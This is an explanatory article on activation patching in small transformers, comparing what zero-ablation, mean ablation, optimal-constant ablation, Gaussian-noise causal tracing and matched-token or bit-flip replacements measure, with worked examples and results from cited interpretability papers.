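# What zero-ablation, bit-flips and other interventions measure in activation patching of small transformers

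## What is activation patching, and what has to be chosen?

Activation patching is a technique for finding out which parts of a neural network produce a given output. A researcher runs a trained network on an input, overwrites one of its intermediate values (an activation), lets the run continue, and measures how much the output changes. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to recover the algorithms inside trained networks. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for it. The paper advises against "causal tracing" because some researchers use the term for one particular noise-based variant and others for a whole family of experiments.

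The value written over an activation can be zero, an average, random noise or the value that the same part of the network takes on a different input. The rule that supplies this value is the intervention operator. The measured effect depends on the operator, the output measure and the inputs from which averages and samples are taken. According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of a vision network, researchers often leave all of these choices implicit.

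### The parts of a small transformer

A transformer language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in ordinary text and may be digits or bits in a synthetic task. It computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe what happens in between as a series of additions. The model first looks up a vector for each token, the embedding. That vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every later part adds its output. A layer makes two such additions:

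- The attention heads carry information between positions. Each head computes a set of weights over the current and earlier positions, takes the weighted sum of the residual vectors there, transforms it with a learned matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position.
- The MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) works on each position separately. One matrix maps the stream to a longer list of numbers, a nonlinear function acts on each number to give the activation of one neuron, and a second matrix maps the neurons back into the stream.

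After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the stream at the final position into logits. Since everything before it was addition, the logits split into one term per component:

logits = (embedding + sum of all head outputs + sum of all MLP outputs) × unembedding matrix

A component here means any part whose output a researcher can replace, usually a head, an MLP layer or a neuron. GPT-2 small, a language model of about 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP layer, for a total of 144 heads. The smallest models in this literature have one layer.

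In direct logit attribution, researchers read a component's importance directly from that sum. This method has two limits. Transformers normalise the stream, dividing it by its own standard deviation, so the size of one term depends on all the others. Also, a head in layer 3 may matter mostly because a head in layer 7 uses what it wrote, but that influence is counted in layer 7's term. Overwriting the early head and recomputing everything after it captures both its direct effect on the output and its effect through the later head.

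### One experiment, step by step

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the method with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". An experiment on one MLP layer could run as follows.

1. Run the model on the clean input, the Eiffel Tower prompt, and record the logits for "Paris" and "Rome". This is the clean run.
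2. Obtain the replacement value. Here, run the model on the corrupted input, the Colosseum prompt, and store what the chosen MLP layer outputs at the last token of the landmark's name. This is the corrupted run.
3. Run the clean input again. When the computation reaches the chosen layer and position, substitute the stored vector. Earlier layers are as they were; later ones compute their outputs afresh from the altered stream.
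4. Compare the logits of this patched run with those of the clean run.

The researcher then repeats steps 3 and 4 for every component of interest. Step 2 is unnecessary if the replacement is zeros, and involves running the model on many inputs if the replacement is an average.

The experimenter also chooses which activations to replace together. For one task Zhang and Nanda overwrote a head's output at all positions, and for another they overwrote MLP activations at a single token. The two prompts must also line up, so that each vector goes to the corresponding position in the other prompt. Zhang and Nanda swap in words with the same number of tokens. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, instead copies activations along the positions that both inputs share. Overwriting an activation with itself should change nothing, which provides a simple test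 for errors in the code. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) reports a difference of exactly 0.0 on this test.

### The margin and the signed effect

The output measure throughout is the margin, or logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of one chosen wrong answer. In the example, it is logit("Paris") minus logit("Rome"). Heimersheim and Nanda prefer it to probability for two reasons. First, a component that raises both cities' logits equally, perhaps because it detects that a place name comes next, does not change the margin. Second, the margin is close to linear in what components add to the stream, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. Zhang and Nanda add that probability can miss components that work against the correct answer.

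When the patch goes into the clean run, the signed effect is

effect = clean margin − patched margin

A positive effect means that the replaced activation supported the correct answer, relative to whatever took its place, and a negative one means that it worked against it. When clean activations go into the corrupted run, the order of subtraction changes so that the sign keeps its meaning:

effect = patched margin − corrupted margin

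Dividing either quantity by the gap between the two unpatched runs gives the normalised effect:

normalised effect = effect ÷ (clean margin − corrupted margin)

Suppose the clean margin is 4 and the corrupted margin is −4, and overwriting an MLP layer in the clean run lowers the margin to 1. The signed effect is 4 − 1 = 3. Dividing by 8, the difference between the clean and corrupted margins, gives a normalised effect of 0.375. A normalised effect of 1 would mean that this replacement alone moved the margin all the way from its clean value to its corrupted value. Normalised effects usually lie between 0 and 1, but they can fall outside that range.

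Papers use different sign conventions. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) subtracts the patched margin from the baseline, as above. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) patches between inputs with low and high counts of some evidence. It uses patched minus clean in one direction and clean minus patched in the other, so a positive number always means movement towards the donor. A reader who assumes the wrong convention will read the signs backwards.

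The denominators also differ. *reward-lens* divides by the original margin alone, so a score of 1.0 means the model's preference has vanished. In the invented case, a patched margin of 0 scores 1.0 on that scale and 0.5 on the scale used here. When the patch goes into the corrupted run, a score of 0.5 can be misleading, because a patch that only damages the model, leaving it indifferent between Paris and Rome, also raises the margin from −4 to 0. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend looking at the two logits separately. A denominator that is small or changes sign is a worse problem, because it inflates or reverses the ratio. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which applies patching to a transformer that classifies sprays of particles, checks its test sample for such denominators.

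### Noising and denoising

Patching can be done by noising, which puts corrupted activations into a clean run to find what breaks the behaviour, or by denoising, which puts clean activations into a corrupted run to find what restores it. The Colosseum experiment above was an example of noising, which need not involve random noise.

If the margin were a sum of independent contributions, replacing component A would shift it by the same amount in either direction, down in noising and up in denoising. That amount would be A's clean contribution minus its corrupted one. Real components interact, so the direction matters. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a toy circuit whose output depends on two components, A and B. If the circuit needs both (A AND B), noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one does not restore the answer because the other is still corrupted. If either suffices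 (A OR B), noising only one does not break the circuit because the other is still intact, and denoising either one restores the answer.

This is why noising is usually described as a test of whether an activation is necessary, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient. Either result holds only for the chosen pair of inputs. Sufficiency also depends on the rest of the network, which keeps running during the patch. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* cautions that recovering the behaviour by replacing some heads inside the full model does not prove that those heads could produce it on their own.

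### The intervention operators

In the table, h(x) stands for a component's output on the current input x, and x′ for some other input.

| Operator | Where the replacement value comes from | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-ablation | No data at all: a vector of zeros | 0 |
| Mean ablation | The component's average output over a reference set of inputs | average of h(x′) |
| Optimal constant | A search for the one fixed vector that leaves the model with the lowest loss | constant c with minimal loss |
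| Noise | The same input with random noise on its token embeddings, or a random draw with the component's usual mean and spread | h(x + noise), or a random vector |
| Resample ablation | The component's output on another input, drawn from a chosen distribution | h(x′) |
| Bit-flip patch | The component's output on the same input with one binary variable reversed | h(x with one bit reversed) |
| Sign-flip | The component's own output, multiplied by minus one | −h(x) |

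*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats every deletion method, including zero-ablation, as setting an activation to some value v, and compares v with the values the activation takes naturally. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also calls zero arbitrary, since nothing in training makes it a neutral value for the model. Replacing a component's output with a constant removes whatever varies in it, while replacing it with a sampled value also adds information from wherever that value came from. A bit-flip patch changes only what depends on one variable. A sign-flip keeps the activation's size and reverses its direction. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) did this to the negative outputs of selected neurons.

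Papers use the same name for ablations that insert different values. For mean ablation in GPT-2 small, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) averages a head's activations over 96 prompts and all token positions together. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* averages over the task's corrupted inputs, and *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* averages over inputs from the opposite class, so its "mean patching" is a way of inserting the other answer. "Resample" also varies in meaning. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* uses it for a random pick from a pool of stored activations, while *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses it for the value on the one counterfactual input paired with the current prompt. A report of "mean" or "resample" ablation is incomplete unless it states the reference set, meaning the inputs that the replacement values come from.

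Zero-ablation, mean ablation and ablation with the optimal constant may not involve a corrupted run. Without one, the researcher has to choose a denominator for the normalised effect.

### How the method developed

The early experiments were closer to pruning. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiplied each attention head by a switch they could set to zero and measured the effect on an English–French translation model. When they removed heads one at a time, only 8 of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder changed the translation score significantly. Removing four of those eight raised the score, so even these early experiments found negative components. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, date the zero-ablation of heads to this work.

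Replacing an activation with its value on a different input came from causal mediation analysis, a statistical framework for splitting an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied it to gender bias in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. In their example, the model's ratio of "he" to "she" after "The nurse said that" was about 0.14, and replacing "nurse" with "man" raised it to about 13.1. To find the indirect effect of a neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set only that neuron to its value under "man". For attention heads they swapped "she" and "he", and in GPT-2 small, changing ten heads together matched the effect of changing all 144. Both swaps are precursors of the bit-flip patch, although the change from "nurse" to "man" is less clean because it removes the occupation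 along with the stereotype.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) corrupted the prompt with noise instead of using a second prompt. They added Gaussian noise, with three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, to the tokens naming a subject, so that the model could no longer recall the fact. Then they restored hidden states from the clean run one at a time. In GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring the single best state in the middle layers raised it by 8.7. They took this as evidence that middle MLP layers store facts. Zhang and Nanda later found that the corresponding peak was two to five times higher with noise than when the subject was swapped for another.

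Also in 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed causal scrubbing, which tests a hypothesis about a network by replacing activations with those from other inputs that are equivalent under the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the replacements should preserve the network's behaviour. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* credits this work with making resample ablation a common alternative to mean ablation.

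### Why small transformers

Most of these choices involve sampling, such as which prompts to average over and which counterfactual to draw. In a small model trained on a synthetic task, a researcher can often run every input instead. A task on eight bits has only 256 inputs and 1,024 pairs of inputs that differ in exactly one bit, so a researcher can run them all, compute the mean activation exactly and check whether a patched state ever occurs naturally. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) came close to this with small transformers trained on addition, patching every valid matched pair in a 1,000-example test set, typically 200 to 400 pairs per output position. It measured how often the predicted digit changed, which is easy to interpret but omits the sign of the effect and any effect too small to change the digit.

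The other advantage is that the task's rule is known. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) trained two-layer transformers on Rule 150, under which each cell's next state is the parity of its own bit and its two neighbours' bits. Flipping neighbour bits cut accuracy to about 6%, and the experimenters then patched clean activations back in to see which ones restored the answer. Because they knew the rule, they knew which bits matter and what the right output is after a flip. Knowing the rule is not enough to identify the network's algorithm, though, because several internal procedures can compute the same parity.

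GPT-2 small offers neither advantage in full. Researchers approximate them with templates such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the model should answer "Mary" and changing one name reverses the answer. Zhang and Nanda averaged over 500 such prompts, sampled from a family of sentences that covers only a small part of what the model handles.

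## What do zero, mean and other constant replacements measure?

Zero-ablation and mean ablation both overwrite a component's output with one fixed vector, whatever the input. To compare them, write the component's output a on input x as a sum of two parts:

a(x) = μ + δ(x)

A component's output on an input x can be written as μ + δ(x), where μ is its average output over a set of inputs and δ(x) is the difference from that average. Zero-ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only δ(x). *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses this decomposition to explain why the two methods give different results.

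Since μ is the same for every input in the set, only δ(x) carries information about which input the model received. Mean ablation removes only δ(x), so it measures what the component contributes by responding to the input. Zero-ablation also removes μ, so it measures this contribution together with the effect of removing a constant.

The choice of constant can matter a lot. Suppose a model reads one bit and has to repeat it. One component adds 3 to the difference logit("1") − logit("0") when the bit is 1 and adds 1 when the bit is 0, so μ is 2 and δ is +1 or −1. The rest of the model always adds −2.

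| | Bit is 1 | Bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit("1") − logit("0"), intact model | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| The same after zero-ablation | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| The same after mean ablation | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Signed effect of zero-ablation on the margin | 3 | −1 |
| Signed effect of mean ablation on the margin | 1 | 1 |

After mean ablation, the model gives the two answers equal probability, which is reasonable because it has lost its only information about the bit. After zero-ablation, it always answers "0" because nothing offsets the −2. When the bit is 0, the two ablations have effects of opposite sign.

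Averaged over the two inputs, both signed effects equal 1. The contribution of μ cancels because each answer is correct half the time and the margin is linear in what the component adds. It does not cancel under a nonlinear measure such as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions agree and grows as they move apart. The average KL divergence from the intact model's predictions is about 0.11 after mean ablation and 0.54 after zero-ablation, so nearly four fifths of the damage from zero-ablation here comes from removing a constant.

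Direct logit attribution, which measures a component's importance by its term in the sum of logits, has the same baseline. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) shows that if the normalisation factor stays fixed, the size of a layer's term equals the direct effect of zero-ablating that layer, meaning the part of the effect that does not pass through later layers. A direct logit attribution score therefore includes μ. Subtracting the component's average term from the score gives the direct effect of mean ablation instead.

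### Why zero is not a neutral value

The −2 in the example represents an adjustment that training can make anywhere in a network. Later layers learned their weights while μ was present in the residual stream. If a head always adds about 2 along some direction, a later neuron that should respond only when another 1 is added can learn a threshold of 2.5. When zero-ablation removes the head's output, the neuron no longer fires on any input, even when other heads supply a smaller amount of the same information. McGrath and colleagues accordingly describe zero as typically off-distribution for networks that did not learn to cope with missing layers.

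The first token position is the clearest case. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, put the same padding token in front of every prompt they gave to GPT-2 small. Because heads cannot attend to later positions, each activation at the padding token is the same on every prompt. It therefore equals its mean, μ, and mean ablation leaves it unchanged. Zero-ablation would change it, possibly with large effects, because attention heads may attend to this position when no other token gives a strong signal. Li and Janson therefore excluded the position from their zero-ablations and treated it as part of the architecture. A researcher who zeroes a head at every position, including the first, will count the effect of removing this constant as part of the head's importance.

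Normalisation is a second source of trouble. McGrath and colleagues studied a model with RMSNorm, which divides the stream vector z by its root mean square before the next computation reads it:

RMSNorm(z) = G × z ÷ σ(z), where σ(z) = √(average of the squared entries of z)

G is a set of learned scaling factors. GPT-2 uses the related LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the entries first. Under both, removing one component's output changes the scale of everything else. Suppose the stream has only two entries, (3, 4), and one component wrote the 3. The divisor σ is 3.54, so the second entry becomes 4 ÷ 3.54 = 1.13 (with G set to 1). After zero-ablation of that component, the stream is (0, 4), the divisor falls to 2.83, and the second entry becomes 1.41. This is a quarter larger than before, even though the output of the component that wrote the 4 hasn't changed.

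The same rescaling happens at the input of each later layer and again before the unembedding. Mean ablation also changes the divisor, because it removes δ(x), but it keeps μ's contribution to the length of the stream. If a component's output is mostly constant, mean ablation changes the scale only slightly.

### When zero is the right baseline

Some training methods make zero a meaningful replacement. Layer dropout and stochastic depth skip whole layers at random during training, so the remaining layers regularly run without them. Li and Janson note that later computation can then learn to treat a zero as the absence of information, and that zero-ablation becomes an accurate measure of what the component supplied. This requires training to drop the same kind of unit that the researcher later removes. Ordinary dropout zeroes scattered individual numbers, so it rarely if ever removes a whole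 head.

Retraining a model this way for interpretability has drawbacks, which Li and Janson also point out. The retrained model is no longer the one the researcher set out to explain. The training also encourages redundancy, since any component might be absent, and a computation spread over many components is harder to locate.

Pruning is another case, because an engineer who deletes a head to save computation, and puts nothing in its place, gives the later layers exactly the zeros that zero-ablation gives them. Michel and colleagues' early experiments on translation heads fit this description. But an engineer could keep μ with almost no extra computation by adding it to a bias, a fixed vector that the layer adds anyway. Li and Janson describe similar pruning methods, which multiply a block's output by a factor γ and add a learned constant β, so that the block outputs β once γ reaches 0.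 Zero-ablation measures how much worse the model does when a component is deleted without any such repair.

Zero-ablation is also harmless where μ is close to zero, because zero- and mean-ablation then insert nearly the same vector. The common ReLU activation function turns negative numbers into zeros, so a ReLU neuron outputs exactly zero on many ordinary inputs. Setting a single ReLU neuron to zero therefore does not put it in an unusual state.

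Park and colleagues chose zero-ablation for a different reason. They wanted to know how scores on mathematics benchmarks change when a group of heads is switched off completely. Their prompts varied in length, content and stage of reasoning, and they saw no reference set that would give a faithful μ. They tried mean ablation in a pilot on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, using problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). Replacing five heads from the reasoning circuit with their averages at each position lowered the score from about 60 to about 50, and so did replacing five heads from the original base model. They took this as a sign that mean ablation distinguished poorly between groups of heads, and used zero-ablation as a deliberately aggressive test.

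The pilot does not establish that, because the drops would also be equal if the two sets mattered equally. In the main experiment with the same model and benchmark, zero-ablation of five to ten reasoning heads lowered the score from 66.2 to 59.0, and zero-ablation of base-model heads lowered it to 53.0, so the base-model heads appeared somewhat more important. Park and colleagues had identified a third group of heads on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and zeroing those took the scores on all four benchmarks to 0. The model may have lost the ability to write coherent text, in which case the result would reveal little about how it does mathematics. In the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, zeroing any of the three groups raised the score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination from 40.0 to between 50.0 and 53.3. Park and colleagues read a large drop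 only as evidence that the heads are necessary under complete removal, and do not claim that it estimates the heads' role in the intact mechanism.

### Which inputs to average over

The mean μ depends on the reference set. Information shared by all the reference inputs stays in μ, so mean ablation cannot measure its effect.

The first choice is whether to average over token positions. For a component's output at position t, the decomposition has three terms:

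a(x, t) = μ + (μ_t − μ) + (a(x, t) − μ_t)

In this equation, μ is the average over all inputs and positions, and μ_t is the average over inputs at position t alone. Ablation with the pooled mean μ removes the second and third terms, while ablation with the positional mean μ_t removes only the third. In a fixed template, such as the sentence about John and Mary at the office, position determines grammatical role. At the position of the second name, μ_t keeps what the component writes for names in general but loses which name it was. The pooled mean also loses the information that the token is a name, and inserts an average of what the component writes at names, verbs and commas. The pooled mean in *Conditional Co-Ablation* therefore removes more than the positional means that Li and Janson used on the same task in the same model.

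When prompts differ in length, positional means at late positions are averages over fewer prompts. Li and Janson averaged over 20,000 prompts, but few reached the latest positions. At the last position of the longest prompt, the mean would be that prompt's own activation, so mean ablation there would remove nothing. To avoid this, they pooled all positions from the length of the shortest prompt onwards.

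The second choice is whether to average over the task's own inputs or counterfactual ones. The John-and-Mary template belongs to a task called indirect object identification (IOI), in which every prompt repeats one name and the model has to give the other. Suppose a head writes the same vector whenever it detects a repeated name, and later heads depend on that vector. The head's output is constant over IOI prompts, so δ(x) is zero and ablation with the task mean has no effect, however much the model relies on the head. Kevin Wang and colleagues (2022), who introduced the task, instead averaged over prompts that keep the template but use random distinct names. Because no name repeats in these prompts, ablation with their mean removes the signal that a name was repeated.

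Averaging over an unbalanced set of inputs can also accidentally put an answer into the constant. Suppose a component tracks the parity of eight bits. Its average output over all 256 inputs favours neither parity, but its average over the 128 even-parity inputs contains whatever it writes for "even", so inserting that average pushes every odd-parity input towards the wrong answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* does this deliberately by using opposite-class averages.

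Sometimes the reference set comes from a related task. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines how models learn from examples in the prompt to add one to every sum. To ablate the heads responsible, it replaced their outputs at the final "=" sign with the average over 100 ordinary addition prompts. This average keeps what the heads do in normal addition but removes their contribution to adding the extra one. Mean ablation, zero-ablation and replacement with values from individual ordinary prompts all reduced the off-by-one answers to 0% and raised the ordinary answers to 100%. Because these accuracies are at the floor and ceiling, they can't show smaller differences between the three methods, though the margin might.

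### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson proposed choosing the constant by search. They start from a definition of importance: how well could the model have performed on a task if it had to do without the component, with everything else in the model left as it is? They measure performance by the loss gap, Δ. For a task with input distribution D,

Δ = average over x from D of L(patched model's prediction on x, intact model's prediction on x)

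where L is the KL divergence. The gap is 0 if the patch changes none of the model's predictions.

Li and Janson define total ablation as removing a component by replacing its value with one that is statistically independent of the current input. Zero, the mean and an activation from an unrelated random input all meet this condition. Adding noise to the original activation does not, because part of the original value remains. An activation from a counterfactual prompt paired with the current one also fails, because the two prompts share most of their words.

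Even a total ablation can do damage in two ways. Deletion is the loss of information about x that later layers would have used. Spoofing is the insertion of misleading information, so that later layers respond as they would to a different input, or in a way they never responded to any training input. In the one-bit example, mean ablation only deletes. Zero-ablation also spoofs, because later layers respond to the zero as if it were strong evidence for a 0. Li and Janson want to measure deletion alone, and they reduce spoofing as far as a constant allows by using

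a* = the constant a that minimises the average over x from D of L(M(x, a), M(x))

where M(x) is the intact model's prediction and M(x, a) is its prediction with the component's output set to a.

No total ablation can have a smaller gap than replacing the component's output with a*. Any total ablation draws its replacement from a distribution that does not depend on x, so its expected loss is a weighted average of the losses from individual constants, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest member. Since a* already deletes everything the component conveys about x, Li and Janson attribute any excess gap under zero, mean or resample ablation entirely to spoofing.

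The mean is optimal when the model's output depends linearly on the component and the loss is squared error (Li and Janson also require the linear map to be independent of the component's value). It is also optimal in the one-bit example, because of the symmetry. Most of a transformer is far from linear, and there is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson started from the mean and improved it by gradient descent. For heads, they restricted the search to vectors that the head's output matrix can produce.

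They compared the operators on IOI in GPT-2 small, ablating each head and MLP layer in turn.

| Replacement | Optimal gap as a share of this operator's gap (median component) | Rank correlation with paired counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample, from a random task prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean over task prompts | 33.0% | 0.825 |
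| Paired counterfactual prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, the zero-ablation gap was nine times the optimal one. On Li and Janson's reading, spoofing accounted for about nine tenths of what zero-ablation measured and about two thirds of what mean ablation measured. For a typical component in this task, it made little difference to the size of the gap whether the mean was taken over task prompts or counterfactual prompts. The choice could still matter greatly for a few heads of the kind described above.

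The second column of numbers compares how the operators rank the components. Zero-ablation gave the ranking least like that of paired counterfactuals, and optimal ablation gave the ranking most like it. This comparison measures only agreement between methods, because nobody knows the true importance of each component in GPT-2 small. Optimal ablation has the smallest gap among total ablations by definition, so the finding is how much the gaps differ, and the fact that its gap is smallest is not evidence in its favour.

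Li and Janson also repeated Meng and colleagues' experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's embeddings with a fitted constant instead of adding noise. They measured the share of the lost probability recovered by restoring groups of layers. Restoring five neighbouring attention layers at the last token recovered up to 42.6% with the constant and up to 20.2% with noise. Around layers 15 to 23, which seem to matter little, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Part of the higher peak comes from the fitting, because they chose the constant for each restored component to maximise recovery. The lower average in the middle layers is more persuasive, since the fitting would tend to raise that too.

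Optimal ablation has limits that matter in small models trained on synthetic tasks. Li and Janson acknowledge that a component may convey information so exact that no constant is neutral. Suppose a component always writes +1 or −1 to record a partial parity. The mean is 0, a value that later layers never received in training, and their response to it could be arbitrary. If that response raises the loss enough, the optimal constant will lie near +1 or −1. Optimal ablation will then minimize the loss but still spoof the component's signal, making the model behave as if the partial parity were the same on every input.

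The fitted constant might also activate a mechanism that the intact model does not use for the task. Li and Janson consider this unlikely for complex tasks because they think dormant mechanisms would waste capacity. But McGrath and colleagues found that later attention layers compensated for ablated ones in a 7-billion-parameter model, even though it was trained without dropout, so some kind of spare capacity exists.

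The loss gap also doesn't show whether a component supported the correct answer or worked against it, because KL divergence is never negative and any change to the intact model's predictions increases it. A researcher who needs a signed effect can insert a* and measure the margin, but the search for a* did not optimize the margin.

### Peak ablation and later practice

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, proposed replacing a neuron's activation with its most common value, which they call peak ablation. They suppose that a neuron has a default activation when nothing relevant is in the input, and that a replacement adds more noise the further it lies from this default. To find the most common value, they sorted each neuron's activations into narrow bins and took the midpoint of the fullest one. The neurons were single entries of the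 vectors inside attention heads, and most had distributions centred on zero, so the peak, the mean and zero often nearly coincided. Ablating a random half of these neurons in Mistral 7B lowered next-token accuracy from 60.1% to 51.3% with peak values, 49.7% with means and 48.0% with zeros. But in the text model RoBERTa, with 90% of the neurons ablated, accuracy was 6.4% with peak values and 11.2% with zeros, and in a vision transformer the three constants did not differ significantly.

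Neither optimal nor peak ablation has become the standard. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, bases all its evaluations on activations from counterfactual inputs and includes mean and optimal ablation only as baselines. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) also takes its replacement values from the corrupted prompt, and warns that mean or zero values can substantially change the accuracy of its circuits. Park and colleagues left optimal ablation for future work.

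Zero-ablation and mean ablation are both still used, often together. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* ran its main experiments with zero-ablation and repeated them with means as a check. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) took means at each position over corrupted inputs. The circuits it tested in larger models almost stopped working under zero-ablation but kept part of their accuracy under mean ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* compares replacements in GPT-2 small, where it looks for backup heads, which take over when another head fails. One of its baselines scores each head by the effect of ablating it alone. Under this baseline, a backup head scored higher than a randomly chosen other head about 60% of the time with zero-ablation (chance is 50%), 75% with mean ablation, and 69% with values drawn from other prompts and positions.

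The usual reason for preferring counterfactual inputs, given by Mueller and colleagues, is that a component then takes only values it would actually produce. In the one-bit example, the component outputs only 1 or 3, but zero-ablation sets it to 0 and mean ablation sets it to 2.

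## What do noise and activations from other inputs measure?

A researcher can let the model compute the replacement values instead of choosing a constant. The model can be run on the same prompt with random noise added to some of the token embeddings, or on a different prompt. Only an ordinary second prompt guarantees values that occur on ordinary inputs.

### Gaussian noise in causal tracing

Meng and colleagues' causal tracing method runs a model three times on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", whose correct continuation is "Seattle".

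1. Run the model on the prompt and store every internal state.
2. Run it again with noise added to the embeddings of the tokens that name the Space Needle, and record how far the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but overwrite one state, at one token and one layer, with its stored clean value. Record how much of the probability returns.

In symbols, with σ for the standard deviation of the embedding entries:

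noisy embedding = embedding + ε, where each entry of ε is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3σ

indirect effect = P("Seattle") in run 3 − P("Seattle") in run 2

A large indirect effect means that the one restored state carries enough information about the subject to move the model back toward its original answer, even though the subject's tokens are still noisy. In GPT-2 XL, restoring the outputs of several neighbouring MLP layers together at the last subject token raised the probability of that answer by up to 6.6 percentage points, while doing the same with attention layers raised it by only 1.6.

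If the entries of an embedding average about zero, the noise vector is about three times as long as the embedding and nearly perpendicular to it. Normalisation then shrinks the sum, which leaves the original embedding at about a third of its usual size (1 ÷ √10). A decoder built for the purpose could still recover the name, because GPT-2 small's embeddings have 768 entries and, along the direction of the original embedding, its own contribution is about nine times the standard deviation of the noise (√768 ÷ 3). The model fails because it never learned to read embeddings with so much noise, so the fall in probability reflects how well it tolerates noise as well as how much it relies on the name.

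Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with noise just below the level in the original experiments, the model can still give the right answer, and then there is no damage to repair by restoring a clean state. They wrote in 2024 that researchers had not used the method much recently, largely because the corruption can be ineffective. Meng and colleagues, however, reported that their results were robust under different noise settings.

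The method is still in use. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) uses the factor of 3 on models that route each token through a few of many alternative MLP blocks. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how models evaluate sources, also uses this factor and averages over 10 draws of noise. In some of the study's conditions, the noise barely changed the prediction, so the denominator of the normalised effect was near zero. The researchers therefore clipped the most extreme values.

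### What a matched token can and cannot find

Matched-token replacement, which Zhang and Nanda call symmetric token replacement, swaps the key words of a prompt for others of the same kind and length, such as "the Eiffel Tower" for "the Colosseum". Patching can then only detect components whose output differs between the two prompts.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find components that treat Merkel and Biden differently. A component that only encodes "the answer is a country" would write the same vector on both prompts, so patching it would have no effect. Finding that component requires patching from a prompt whose answer is not a country.

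Noise on Merkel's name disturbs information about which person the prompt names, that she is a politician, and that the tokens are a name at all, without isolating any one of them. A component that depends on any of these can show an effect, and we can't tell from the experiment which one was responsible.

Different swaps therefore ask different questions about the same prompt. For "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda suggest an Italian translation to find where the model represents the language, and "The Louvre is in" to find where it handles the landmark. Patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" finds what determines which attribute the model recalls. They make a similar list for the IOI task, where the clean prompt has the names "John and Mary … John" and the answer is "Mary":

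| Names in the corrupted prompt | What changes | What patching can find |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | The answer is now the first name instead of the second | Components that carry the answer's name or its position |
| Mary and John … Mary | The answer changes but is still the second name | Components that carry the answer's name, but not its position |
| John and Mary … Alice | No name repeats | Components that detect a repetition |
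| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the names | All the components that matter for the task |

They recommend small changes for exploring what each component tracks, and changes to every relevant variable for confirming a complete hypothesis.

Matching also restricts which prompts a researcher can study. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which examines how models recover from damaged inputs, patched only prompts with replaced or misspelt words, because dropping words or inserting distractors would have changed the number of tokens. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes software that builds pairs from a user's own data, for example by replacing a named entity with another of the same type. By default, the software discards pairs with different token counts. It can also paraphrase a prompt,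 but Seth and colleagues use paraphrases only to test a circuit they have already found. If both prompts in a pair have the same answer, there is no difference for patching to explain.

### Noise and token swaps on the same tasks

Zhang and Nanda made the main comparison of the two corruptions in 2023, using models that were then two to four years old. They always used denoising.

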